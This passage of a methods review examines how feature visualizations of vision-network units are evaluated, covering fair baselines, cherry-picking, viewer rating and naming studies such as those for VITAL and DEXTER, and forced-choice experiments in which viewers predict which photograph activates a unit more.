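The multifaceted paper, published earlier in 2016, also has a comparison, and its caption gives the same rule for choosing classes in almost the same words. Nguyen and colleagues added a second rule for their own method, which produces ten images per class, one for each cluster of photographs. They always printed the image from the largest cluster, which prevented them from choosing the most attractive of the ten. They suspected that this rule also somewhat reduced the quality of the printed images, since a cluster may be large only because the program failed to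 divide it further.

For the figure, Nguyen and colleagues apparently copied the images for three earlier methods but re-ran Mahendran and Vedaldi's method themselves, with slightly different smoothing. They thought their version gave slightly better results than the original. They also ran variants, such as smoothing without the random shifts, and judged several of these better than the copied images. Readers can't tell how much of that difference comes from the technique rather than the team's tuning.

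Another DGN-AM figure compares the synthesized images with photographs instead of with a rival method's images. For each unit, it shows nine synthesized images beside the nine photographs from ImageNet's validation set that activate the unit most. Activation rank determines which photographs appear, so the authors can't hand-pick them. However, the authors don't say how they chose the units or the synthesized images.

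This design makes realism easy to judge because readers can compare the synthesized images with real photographs, but how closely the two should match is less clear. In 2016, the authors used the figure to show how good their images were. In the 2019 survey, they used it to show that DGN-AM's images have limited diversity because they resemble the top nine photographs so closely.

The top nine photographs are also an incomplete record of what a unit responds to. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel whose top nine all showed human faces, although it responded to the faces of cats and lions too. Another channel responded to flowers on a blanket although its top nine contained no flowers, and its synthesized images partly showed this response. A synthesized image that differs from the top nine may therefore be wrong, or it may show something missing from the photographs. In later experiments,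 natural examples helped viewers predict a unit's response better than synthesized images did.

### Copied images and re-run baselines

Authors can obtain baseline images by copying published ones or by running the earlier method again. Copied images reflect the earlier authors' choices of class, settings and starting point. They probably show the earlier method at its best, which makes them a demanding standard. Re-running the method lets authors compare both methods on the same unit and network, but they then set up the baseline themselves and have an incentive to make it look worse.

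A simple calculation shows how much unequal effort can distort the result. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the authors print the best of k attempts with the new method and the best of j attempts with the baseline. Each of the k + j attempts is equally likely to be the best of all, so the new method looks better with probability

k / (j + k)

| Attempts with the new method | Attempts with the baseline | Chance that the new method looks better |
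|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% |

In a figure with ten classes, if the new method gets four attempts per class and the published method gets one, the new method would win about eight comparisons even if it were no better. This estimate applies to attempts with different random starts and, more loosely, to attempts with different settings.

When images are copied from earlier papers, the number of runs they were selected from is unknown and may be large. If a new method produces better images from a single run per class, with no selection, that is strong evidence that the method is better. In the DGN-AM comparison, the number of runs that the new method's images were selected from is also unknown.

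Copied images can also make a technique look worse than it is if its first users had not found the best settings. In the multifaceted comparison, the images from Yosinski and colleagues look too soft because their program blurs away sharp edges. Nguyen and colleagues then combined blurring with random shifts and gradually reduced the blur as the image developed. They found that this worked as well as the smoothing method they had preferred. A reader who saw only the copied images would have concluded that blurring was inferior, when the problem was how the program applied it.

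### How *VITAL* sets up its baselines

Görgün and colleagues re-ran all their baselines. They compared *VITAL* with Fourier-based visualization, MACO and DeepInversion, which adjusts a batch of images until their statistics inside the network match those stored from training. They used five networks: ResNet50, DenseNet121, ConvNeXt and two vision transformers.

Fourier-based visualization and MACO ran on all five networks. DeepInversion ran only on ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and the team write that it is not compatible with vision transformers. The main comparisons on the other three networks therefore lack the baseline whose images the team considered the easiest of the three to interpret. An extended table of scores in the appendix adds a fourth baseline.

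Görgün and colleagues set the baseline settings themselves, though not from scratch:

| Method | Where the settings came from |
|---|---|
| DeepInversion | adapted from its official code, without an optional extension |
| MACO | image changes as its authors suggest |
| Fourier-based visualization | the MACO settings, with the strength of each wave free to vary |
| *VITAL* | chosen by the team, with separate layer weights for different networks |

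Running Fourier-based visualization with MACO's settings is a good way to isolate what MACO adds, since only one thing differs, but it is less fair to the older method. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert developed that method in *Feature Visualization* on GoogLeNet, an older network, and nobody adjusted its settings for the five newer networks.

The team tuned *VITAL* for each network by adjusting how much each layer counts. They gave the final block of layers a weight of 100 in DenseNet121 and 0.1 in one of the vision transformers, while most other weights were 1. They describe no comparable tuning of MACO. *VITAL* also uses more information, because it matches its image to 50 photographs of the class, whereas MACO uses only an average over natural photographs. The photographs are a legitimate part of the method, but some of the improvement may come from them.

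The team otherwise treated the baselines well. They tried DeepInversion with batches of 1 and 64 images and used 64, which scored better, in their main comparison. They ran MACO at widths of 224 and 1,024 pixels and found the larger images easier for people to read, even though the computed scores did not improve. The caption of the main image comparison doesn't specify which width it shows.

That figure shows the methods side by side for ResNet50 and one vision transformer. Görgün and colleagues call the images "example class visualizations" and don't say how they chose the classes. They report using three random seeds for each ImageNet category, so choosing the figure's classes at random would have taken almost no extra computing. The 2016 DGN-AM comparison is stricter in this respect.

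Two figures in the appendix do show hidden units chosen at random, with four units of ResNet50 in each. Random selection is better practice, but the sample is small. Even if all eight units gave good images, a failure rate of up to about 31 per cent would still be plausible at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

*VITAL* puts most of its failure examples in the appendix, and the caption of the main comparison directs readers there. For ResNet50, the team describe the images of a vacuum cleaner and an ambulance as hard to interpret and the Persian cat as unrealistic in structure. For one vision transformer, the images for "scorpion" and "water snake" do not clearly show the animal. In the main text, the team acknowledge that every method, including theirs, struggles with complex spatial arrangements. These examples show the kinds of failure to expect, but not how common they are. The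 team also ran a user study in which viewers preferred *VITAL*'s images.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

Each of these conditions prevents a particular error:

| Condition | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Same unit in the same trained network | crediting the method with a difference between networks |
| Equal tuning effort | beating a baseline that nobody adjusted properly |
| Fixed starting points | comparing the best of many runs with a single run |
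| Selection rule set beforehand | choosing classes or units that suit the new method |
| Equal display size | hiding fine grain in one method's images and not in the other's |
| Hidden method labels | judging an image by who made it |
| Failures included | mistaking the best images for typical ones |

The first condition doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison, because a network can suit one method better than another, as CaffeNet suits DGN-AM. Researchers can address this by repeating the comparison on a network used in the baseline's paper.

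To tune methods equally, authors can try the same number of settings for each and choose the settings using units that will not appear in the figure. They can also check a re-run baseline by reproducing an image published by its original authors. If the new version looks clearly worse, the settings or the code are probably wrong.

Methods cannot always be given the same starting point. DGN-AM starts from a code and most older methods start from pixels, so the same random seed does not give them the same starting image. Researchers can instead fix the number of runs in advance and print the image from the first run for every unit.

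Hiding the labels only partly works, because a reader who has seen a few MACO images will recognize the method's repeated patterns. It still helps to shuffle the order for each unit and to keep the authors' verdict on a separate page from the images. Labels that describe the content can also influence readers. In one DGN-AM figure, the team place their images beside photographs from an earlier study and print that study's description of the unit, such as "TV screen", below. They conclude that both sets of images lead to the same interpretation, but a reader who has seen the description can no longer test this independently.

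Authors should select the failures they show in the same way for both methods. In one appendix figure, Görgün and colleagues present four ResNet50 channels for which MACO's images mix unrelated concepts that activate the channel, such as "burrito" and "dog body", and show how *VITAL* separates them. The team picked these channels because MACO's images were mixed, so the figure demonstrates a useful ability but can't show that *VITAL* is better on a typical channel. If they had picked the four worst *VITAL* images and printed MACO's beside them, MACO would probably have looked better than it does on average.

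## Asking viewers to rate, name or prefer images

Researchers can ask recruited viewers to judge images and count their answers, rather than rely on their own judgment or their readers'. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) asked 16 participants to repeat the authors' scoring "to reduce potential author bias". Each participant looked at the natural examples for a feature and answered yes, maybe or no to whether the feature was interpretable. Outsiders have less reason than authors to favour one result, but the meaning of their answers still depends on the question.

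### What each question measures

In a rating task, the viewer sees an image with a label, such as "candle", and scores how well the two match. A high score means that the viewer accepts the label, though they might not have thought of a candle without it.

In free naming, the viewer sees only the image and writes down what it shows. This comes closest to measuring whether an image is recognizable, but it is harder to score because someone has to decide whether "coffee" is a correct answer for "espresso".

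In a preference task, the viewer sees two images of the same unit and picks one. This ranks the methods but doesn't measure how good any of them is. Viewers will prefer a blurred candle to coloured static even if they can't name either, and the best of several bad methods will still rank first. The wording of the question also matters, since "Which looks more real?" and "Which is easier to understand?" can produce different winners.

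For years, researchers who build image generators had asked people whether generated pictures look real. In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) objected that these tests were ad hoc and proposed two standard versions. The first varies how long each picture is shown, to find the exposure time at which a generator's pictures pass as real. The second has no time limit and counts how often people mistake generated pictures for real ones or real ones for generated. These tests suit generators, which are meant to produce realistic pictures, but a neuron image could pass them without showing what the neuron responds to.

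### How a label changes what viewers see

Psychologists have measured the effect of hints using Mooney images, photographs reduced to pure black and white so that most people can't tell at first what they show. In *Effects of meaningfulness on perception*, participants who named 15 of these images without hints were right 11 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 40 per cent with a broad hint, such as "animal" or "musical instrument", and to 52 per cent when participants could choose from a list of 15 answers.

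Blind guessing explains little of that last figure. If a share r of the answers came from real recognition and the rest were even guesses among 15 options, then

r + (1 − r)/15 = 0.52

and r is about 0.49. The list itself helped people see the object or rule out the alternatives. The pictures were the same throughout, so one set of images can be 11, 40 or 52 per cent recognizable depending on what viewers know beforehand.

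Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found a similar effect with the fooling images that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had evolved. Zhou and Firestone showed 200 people 48 of these images, each with the network's label and a label taken at random from another image. People chose the network's label 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They remark that some of the images "make sense" once one knows the label.

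Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed participants adversarial images with all 48 labels displayed at once, and reported that 88 per cent of participants agreed with the network at above-chance rates. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant matched the network on only 4.86 of the 48 images, or about 10 per cent, where guessing would give 2 per cent. The 88 per cent figure is much higher because participants counted as above chance if they made just two matches, and half of those with a single match were also counted. By that rule, 45 per cent of participants would have counted as above chance if everyone had guessed at random. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

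Dujmović and colleagues then showed that the choice of wrong answers strongly affects the result. They took ten of the images and offered four labels for each. When the wrong labels were chosen at random from the original 48, people picked the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time. That fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, when the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the image. For example, one image that the network classified as a volcano contained a bright orange curve, and the wrong labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Researchers who test neuron images by multiple choice can therefore raise their scores by offering implausible alternatives.

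They also measured the effect of cherry-picking. They used a preliminary study to identify the best and worst of the five available images for each of the same ten classes. Viewers shown the best images scored well above chance, while those shown the worst scored below chance.

Many modern neuron images are much clearer than fooling images, and a label adds little to a picture anyone could name. Labels probably make the most difference for borderline images, which are also the most likely to reveal a difference between two competing methods.

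Knowing the label also distorts people's estimates of what others will see. In *We Saw It All Along*, Bernstein, Atance and colleagues (2004) had children and adults watch blurred pictures of common objects gradually become clear. People who knew the object in advance overestimated how well someone their own age who didn't know would identify it. Researchers who judge their own "ostrich" image are in the same position. Telling people about the bias doesn't reliably reduce it, but using viewers who haven't seen the label avoids the problem.

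### The *VITAL* study

Görgün and colleagues used labelled and unlabelled tasks in one study of 58 volunteers, which they ran as an online form. Of those who gave their age, 72 per cent were between 25 and 34. The study had three parts:

| Part | What the viewer saw beside the image | Answer | Questions | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the class name | score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) | 10 classes, chosen at random | *VITAL*, MACO, DeepInversion |
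| 2 | crops of photographs that activate a hidden unit most | score from 1 to 5 | 10 sets of crops | *VITAL*, MACO |
| 3 | nothing | a word or short description | 9 classes | *VITAL*, MACO, DeepInversion |

DeepInversion is missing from the second part because it can't visualize hidden units. The team don't explain how they chose the hidden units for that part or the nine classes for the third. In the second part, they asked viewers to consider both how well an image reflected the crops and how interpretable it was, so a single score covers two qualities.

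In the first two parts, *VITAL* received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. Taken literally, this means at most about one in ten of the other methods' scores were that high. The team published the distribution of scores for every question, and *VITAL* did better on almost every one. They reported that its advantage was especially large for certain animals, "hamburger" and "grand piano".

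The third part is the best evidence of recognizability because viewers had no label. Each question had three versions, one for each method, and participants chose one of three question sets marked only with symbols. This kept anyone from seeing two methods' images of the same class, which could have given the answer away. If the sets were equally popular, about 19 people described each image.

The team scored each description by using a language model to turn the description and the correct class into lists of numbers, then measuring how similar the two lists were. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for *VITAL* than for the other methods. The lowest-scoring 5 per cent of descriptions fell below roughly 0.5 for *VITAL*'s images and below about 0.25 for the other methods' images.

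This procedure gives partial credit and needs no human marker, but the scores are hard to interpret. A similarity of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the viewers were right, and the team don't report what an unrelated description would score. *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, a study of Mooney images, marked each response as correct or incorrect using a list of acceptable answers drawn up beforehand for each image. The same method would have shown what percentage of the *VITAL* images viewers could name.

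The naming task also came last, after participants had scored ten sets of labelled images, so they had some idea of what such images look like and which kinds of object to expect. This probably made naming easier for every method, and the results may be better than first-time viewers would achieve.

In a second study, Görgün and colleagues asked 42 people to use the images to answer questions about a unit's response. The study covered four output units and nine hidden units of ResNet50, all chosen at random. For the output units, viewers were right 100 per cent of the time with *VITAL* and with DeepInversion, 92.86 per cent with MACO and 90.48 per cent with Fourier-based visualization. These percentages fit 42 answers per method, which would mean viewers got three more answers right with *VITAL* than with MACO. For the hidden units, they were right 95.24 per cent of the time with *VITAL*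 and 88.89 per cent with MACO, which fits 120 and 112 correct answers out of 126.

The questions may also have been easy. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a pilot for an earlier study with the same kind of task. Participants in the pilot who saw no visualization were still right 83 per cent of the time, which the researchers attributed to where they had placed the patches that covered part of each photograph. Görgün and colleagues report no group without visualizations, so readers can't tell how much of the 95 or 100 per cent accuracy was due to the visualizations. But MACO's high score here, despite its low ratings in the first study, suggests that viewers can rate an image poorly and still answer correctly.

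### How much the reference photographs contribute

Because *VITAL* matches its images to real photographs, some of what viewers recognize may come from the photographs rather than the unit. This concern is greatest for output units, where the class label alone determines which photographs are used. If a network recognized ambulances only by a red stripe, the reference photographs would still show whole ambulances.

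In an experiment in the appendix, the team generated images for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, with and without weighting the network's internal features by their relevance to the class. With the weighting, the image focused on the mushroom's cap and the colour of its spores. The team describe a trade-off between making an image easy for people to interpret and making it faithful to how the network decides. *VITAL* omits the weighting for output units by default, so viewers of the class images were probably judging the version that favours recognizability.

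The team also added 5, 10 or 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set. ResNet50 still assigned the resulting visualizations to the intended class more than 99.8 per cent of the time. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, ranked the right class first for 66.6 per cent of images made from clean sets, but for only 61.0, 56.2 and 47.3 per cent of those made with 5, 10 and 20 wrong photographs. CLIP is only a substitute for human viewers, but the result suggests that how recognizable the images are depends on the reference photographs, even when ResNet50's classifications hardly change.

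The second part of the user study has a related weakness for hidden units. Viewers compared each image with crops that activate the unit strongly, and *VITAL* had matched its image to the statistics of crops selected in the same way. MACO had no such information. *VITAL* would probably have an advantage in this task even if it only summarized the crops.

Görgün and colleagues could reply that the unit's responses determine which crops are used, so the crops are legitimate evidence about what it responds to. That is a good defence of the method, but if viewers have the crops anyway, *VITAL* has to improve on the crops alone. The useful comparison is between people who see only the crops and people who also see the synthesized image.

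### Matching images to an attended region

For *DEXTER*, Carnemolla and colleagues paid 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to compare synthesized images with real photographs. In each photograph, a red area marked the region that mattered for one of the network's features. Each worker judged 15 images, some from *DEXTER* and some from DiffExplainer, an earlier diffusion-based method. For each image, workers said whether it resembled the red area in shape, colour, texture, material, meaning or context, in several of these ways or in none, and explained their answer in writing.

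Workers chose "none" less often for *DEXTER* than for DiffExplainer, and more often saw a similarity in meaning or context. They more often judged DiffExplainer's images to resemble the region in shape, texture or colour. A chi-square test of whether the answers were distributed differently for the two methods gave p = 0.032.

Workers compared the image with something the network used rather than with a class name, which brings the task closer to measuring faithfulness. The study also covered many features, about 70 judging by its 1,500 answers and roughly 10 answers per feature for each method. However, the form asked "What kind of similarity is there", which presupposes some similarity, and seven of the eight options affirmed one. A standard chi-square test also treats all answers as independent, but each worker gave 15, so the p-value of 0.032 might not stay below 0.05 after a correction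 for this.

### A worked preference test

Suppose 50 viewers each see one pair of images, and 32 of them prefer the new method to the baseline. If viewers had no real preference, each choice would be like a coin toss. The exact probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

p = 2 × [ C(50,32) + C(50,33) + … + C(50,50) ] / 2^50 ≈ 0.065

Here C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose k viewers out of 50. The factor of 2 is there because 32 votes for the baseline would have been just as surprising.

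If 32 of 50 viewers prefer the new method, the result misses the usual 5 per cent threshold, because coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven in about one study in 15. One more vote for the new method would meet the threshold, with p ≈ 0.033. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true preference runs from about 49 to 77 per cent, so the study is compatible with both no preference and a strong one. It would be wrong to report that viewers found the methods equally good. If the same proportion, 64 of 100 viewers, had preferred the new method, p would be about 0.007.

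Authors can halve the p-value by using a one-sided test, which checks only whether the new method is better. For the original result, this gives 0.032. The test is legitimate if they chose it before seeing the votes. They can't legitimately recruit more viewers whenever the result falls just short of significance and then report the final p-value as if they had planned on that many viewers.

The calculation requires 50 independent answers. If ten viewers each judge five pairs, their 50 answers may not be independent, because a viewer who dislikes the new method's colours could vote against it all five times.

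### Many viewers and few units

If all 50 viewers saw the same pair of images, even a unanimous vote would apply to only one unit. Adding viewers would make the result for that unit more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the result holds for other units.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the new method's average advantage on a five-point scale differs between units with a standard deviation of 0.8, and viewers' judgements of its advantage on the same unit differ with a standard deviation of 1. With m randomly chosen units and n viewers for each, the standard error of the overall advantage is

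√( 0.8²/m + 1²/(mn) )

The first term depends only on the number of units. Here are four ways to divide 580 judgements, the number that 58 viewers would give on ten units:

| Units | Viewers per unit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 290 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 58 | 0.26 |
| 58 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 580 | 1 | 0.05 |

With ten units, adding an unlimited number of viewers would reduce the standard error only from 0.26 to 0.25. Giving each viewer a different random selection of units would be better.

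Researchers often use few units because the tasks are tiring. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants studied natural examples for two sparse-autoencoder features, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. Even with only two features, this took them 25 minutes on average. The researchers chose both features from among the most strongly activating ones, so the answers are weak evidence about typical features.

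A simple check is to count each unit once. If two methods are equally good, the chance that either one wins on all m units is 2/2^m. This is 50 per cent for two units, 6.25 per cent for five and 3.1 per cent for six, so a study with fewer than six units can't reach the 5 per cent threshold this way. Görgün and colleagues' first task used ten randomly chosen classes, and winning on nine of them would give p ≈ 0.02. Their ratings are therefore fairly good evidence that viewers would also prefer *VITAL*'s images for other output units when they know the class name. The evidence about hidden units is weaker because the team don't say how they selected those units.

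### Blinding, order and agreement

Viewers should not know which method made an image or which method the researchers hope will do best. Even with the names hidden, viewers who see several methods side by side may score the images relative to one another, so a MACO image that would get a 3 alone might get a 2 beside a VITAL image. Showing each viewer only one version of each class, as Görgün and colleagues did in their naming task, avoids these direct comparisons.

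If one method's image always appears first, viewers' habits can affect the result. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* shuffled the images separately for every participant. Görgün and colleagues don't report whether they hid the method names or shuffled the order in their rating tasks.

Researchers also need to decide in advance which answers to discard. *Verifying* removed participants whose explanations of both features were missing or very unspecific. This makes sense when the aim is to test how well an explanation predicts activations. But in a naming test, a vague answer may mean that the image was unrecognizable, so removing it would inflate the success rate.

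Agreement between raters shows how much a verdict depends on who gives it. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who call nearly everything recognizable will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 images recognizable, and they agree on 80 of the 100. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. Raters can also disagree about realism. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) cites an agreement rate of 66 per cent between people who judged how real images looked.

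Low agreement can mean that the images are ambiguous or that the raters were careless. Researchers can tell which by including a few ordinary photographs with obvious content. Raters who disagree about the photographs are probably not paying attention. If they disagree only about the synthesized images, those images are ambiguous.

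## Testing whether viewers can predict a neuron's response

People can like a synthesized image, and even name what it shows, but still be wrong about what the unit responds to. To test whether an image is informative, researchers show it to viewers and ask which of two new photographs activates the unit more strongly. They check the answers against the network's activations, so nobody has to decide what counts as a good answer.

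In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran what they believe was the first test of this kind on units inside a network. Earlier studies had asked people to predict a network's final decisions. In the team's forced-choice test, viewers had to pick one of two images, so guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

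### One trial from start to finish

Before the trial, a program runs the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set through the network and ranks them by how strongly each one activates the unit. Every unit in this study is a channel, so the program averages the channel's responses across each photograph to get one number.

The viewer then sees 20 images on one screen. Nine reference images on one side activate the unit strongly, and nine on the other side give it very low activations. In the synthetic condition, a program generated all 18 references, raising the activation for one group and lowering it for the other. In the natural condition, all 18 are photographs from the two ends of the ranking. The other two images, the queries, appear in the middle and are always photographs, one from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom. The viewer has to pick the query that activates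 the unit strongly.

Suppose the strongly activating references all contain round shapes, while the others contain sharp corners. The queries show a bowl of oranges and a bookcase. The viewer picks the oranges by clicking a number from 1 to 3 beside the picture, where 3 means "very confident". A green frame then marks the right answer. The viewer is correct if the oranges gave the higher activation, even if they chose the oranges because they thought the unit responded to fruit.

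Borowski and colleagues made the test easy by choosing queries from opposite ends of the ranking, because they wanted to estimate the most that reference images could help. The weakly activating query was always among the 20 lowest-ranked photographs. The strongly activating one came from between 91st and 110th place because of a programming error that the team found later, but this is still in the top quarter of 1 per cent.

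### Natural examples against synthesized images

The team tested InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, the network on which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had developed their 2017 method for generating synthetic images. The team used that method with its original settings, so the choice of network did not put the synthetic images at a disadvantage.

In Experiment I, ten people who knew about such networks answered questions on 45 units, with synthetic references, natural references and no references. Experiment II had 23 participants and 80 units, and varied how many references people saw. Some of the same researchers later repeated the comparison online in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), with 260 people who each saw only one kind of reference.

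| Test | Participants | Synthetic references | Natural references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, nine references from each end | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Experiment II, nine references from each end | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| Experiment II, one strongly activating reference | 23 | 64% | 73% |
| Online repeat | 260 | 65% | 84% |

Without references, participants in Experiment I were close to chance. The synthetic images therefore helped a great deal. One way to express this is the share of the possible improvement that the references achieved:

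(accuracy with references − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In Experiment I, viewers shown synthetic images achieved about 64 per cent of the possible improvement over chance, calculated as (0.82 − 0.50)/0.50. With natural examples, the figure was 84 per cent. The team had included natural examples only as a baseline and was surprised that viewers did better with them.

In the three tests with a full set of references, viewers' accuracy was between 84 and 92 per cent with natural examples, but fell from 82 to 72 and then 65 per cent with synthetic images. Experiment I included nine units chosen for being easy to interpret, but this explains only part of the first drop. Even if participants had answered every question about those nine correctly, they would still have scored about 77.5 per cent on the other 36. People in the lab experiments also saw the same units with both kinds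 of reference, so they, unlike the online viewers, could have used what they learned from the natural examples when judging the synthetic images.

One photograph was more informative than one synthesized image, which is especially hard to reconcile with the argument that synthesis isolates what matters. If it does, synthesis should have its greatest advantage when viewers have only one image, because they have no other photographs to help rule out coincidences. When viewers saw nine references from each end instead, their accuracy rose by 18 percentage points with photographs and by 8 with synthesized images.

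When participants answered correctly in Experiment I, they also chose "very confident" much more often with photographs than with synthesized images, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average. They were paying attention, since they missed only 2 of 180 extra trials in which one query was a copy of a reference image.

### Experts, lay people and intuition

Experiment II compared 10 people who knew about convolutional networks with 13 who did not. The researchers told the lay participants that the references were a computer program's "favourite" and "non-favourite" images. Experts and lay people did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs. A study of 23 people could miss a moderate difference, but the result gave the researchers a reason to recruit more untrained people online.

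Borowski and colleagues also asked participants to rate how intuitive the synthesized images were as an explanation of natural examples. Participants did this for three units, using a slider from −100 to +100. All three units came from a selection that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert considered particularly easy to interpret, but the average ratings were close to neutral, and individuals disagreed widely. In Experiment II, participants gave ratings before and after the test, and the average rose significantly for only one unit.

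In interviews, some participants called the synthesized images exhausting to interpret, and four said their gut feeling was more reliable than further thought. A researcher who relied only on these interviews would have underestimated how much these images helped.

Accuracy also varied widely between units. For one unit, only four of ten participants were correct with synthesized images, but nine were correct with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per unit are too few to draw firm conclusions about either case, though they suggest that photographs are not better for every unit. Units with clear object parts or shapes tended to be easy. Units tended to be hard when their reference images had little in common or when a query shared something with both groups of references. The researchers say they were often surprised when participants found the right answer and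 could not tell how they had done it.

### What the comparison of hand-picked units can show

Authors often illustrate a method with units they have chosen, so critics suspect that the images are unusually good. Borowski and colleagues tested this with the nine easy units in Experiment I. Seven came from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's selection, and the team chose the other two because that selection had no suitable unit in two of the layers. They drew the remaining 36 units at random.

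Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not significant for natural references (p = 0.59) or synthetic ones (p = 0.18). The team concluded that hand-picking is a minor concern. In the appendix, however, they analyzed both kinds of reference together and found the difference significant (p = 0.035), though they describe the effect as small, if it exists at all.

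The two non-significant results are weak evidence because the study was so small. Ten participants gave 90 answers on hand-picked units and 360 on random ones in each condition. Treating the answers as independent and using the overall accuracy of 82 per cent, the margin of error for the difference with synthetic references is about

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 × (1/90 + 1/360)) ≈ 0.09

A true advantage of 9 percentage points for hand-picked units would therefore have gone undetected about half the time. With natural references, the same is true of an advantage of about 6 points. Participants were already right 92 per cent of the time with those references, so even a perfect score on the hand-picked units would have been an advantage only slightly larger than that. The real uncertainty is larger, because units differ in difficulty and only nine were hand-picked.

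The extreme queries also make it harder to find a difference between the two groups of units. If one query shows oranges and the other a bookcase, a viewer can succeed with a mediocre image of round shapes, which leaves little room for a better image to improve accuracy. Queries with more similar activations might reveal a difference.

The groups also differed in which of InceptionV1's four parallel processing branches their units came from. All nine hand-picked units came from the pooling branch, while the random units came from all four. This probably mattered little, since Zimmermann and colleagues later noted that accuracy in this experiment did not differ significantly between branches.

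The experiment also covers only one form of cherry-picking, the selection of units. The researchers generated new images for all the selected units with the same settings, using a single method that its inventors had already tuned. They did not pick the best of several images for a unit, so their result does not address the concern that authors printed the best of nine runs. The experiment also measured how informative the images are, while an author who picks images for a figure may be choosing the most recognizable or realistic ones.

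The experiment is more convincing as evidence that natural examples help viewers predict a neuron's response better than synthesized images do. Natural examples did better even on the hand-picked units, so the result can't be explained by a random sample that happened to include units researchers wouldn't show in a paper.

### Whether photographs have an unfair advantage

Both queries are photographs, so critics can object that the test favours reference images that are also photographs. A viewer can compare photographs directly, but has to work out how the strange colours and repeated shapes in a synthesized image correspond to what a photograph shows.

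Borowski and colleagues reply that a test should use natural images because people mostly want to explain how a network handles them. They add that advocates of synthesis say it can show more precisely what a unit responds to because it doesn't depend on natural images. That precision isn't an advantage for this purpose if it doesn't help people predict responses to photographs.

The synthesized reference images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the reference photographs did. The team tried stopping the synthesis once an image matched the photographs' activation. The resulting images had much less contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful, so this simple way of matching the conditions would not have helped the synthesized images.

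The reply is persuasive if the aim is to predict which photographs activate a unit, but less so if the aim is to find out why they do. Suppose a unit responds to lawn mowers, and its nine natural examples all show mowers on grass. A viewer who thinks the unit responds to grass will correctly choose a photograph of a mower on a lawn over one of a kitchen. The test can't distinguish this viewer from one who knows that the unit responds to mowers. Advocates claim that synthesized images show what causes a response better than photographs do.

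### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this claim a second way. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of it. A program tried every position for the patch, then placed it where the activation was lowest in one copy and where the activation was highest in the other. The viewer had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

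In one copy of the mower photograph, the patch might cover the mower, and in the other, a piece of lawn. A viewer who thinks the neuron responds to grass would now choose the wrong copy. The patch was 90 pixels wide, which is 40 per cent of the image's width, and covered 16 per cent of its area.

The covering experiment involved 323 crowdsourced participants. The main results come from five groups of 50, who answered questions on 18 units of InceptionV1. Four of the groups saw nine strongly activating reference images. One group saw synthesized images, one saw natural examples, one saw five photographs and four synthesized images, and one saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region. The fifth group saw no references.

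People without references were right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw synthesized images were right 67 per cent of the time according to the main text and 68 per cent according to the abstract. The other three groups scored 66 to 67 per cent. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

Viewers did better than chance without references because the photograph contains clues. Networks trained on ImageNet often respond to the main object, so people can guess that covering it matters most. The researchers calculated how well someone would score by following simple rules that ignore the unit. Choosing the copy whose patch hid the less varied part of the photograph would give 63 per cent. Choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible would also give 63 per cent, averaged across three authors who each judged which object that was. Using the three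 authors' majority view would give 70 per cent, slightly more than participants achieved with any kind of reference.

The synthesized images produced (0.67 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 18 per cent, of the possible improvement, compared with 64 per cent in Experiment I. Viewers evidently learned much more about which photographs a unit responds to than about which part of a photograph causes the response.

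The margins of error allow a difference of 5 or 6 percentage points in either direction, so this result does not prove that synthesized images and photographs are equally informative. But if synthesized images isolate causes and photographs do not, this test should have shown a clear advantage for synthesized images, and the researchers found none. Showing both kinds together, as researchers often do in practice, did not help either.

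Careless answers probably do not explain the low scores. Participants had to pass practice trials and checks that the team had set in advance. Two authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdsourced groups.

The task itself probably lowered scores. A square patch rarely fits the relevant feature, and for some photographs the two copies gave quite similar activations. People did better when the activations differed more. Accuracy also varied between units, with one clearly below chance and a few much easier than the rest. A better choice of patches might reveal a difference between types of reference that this study did not detect.

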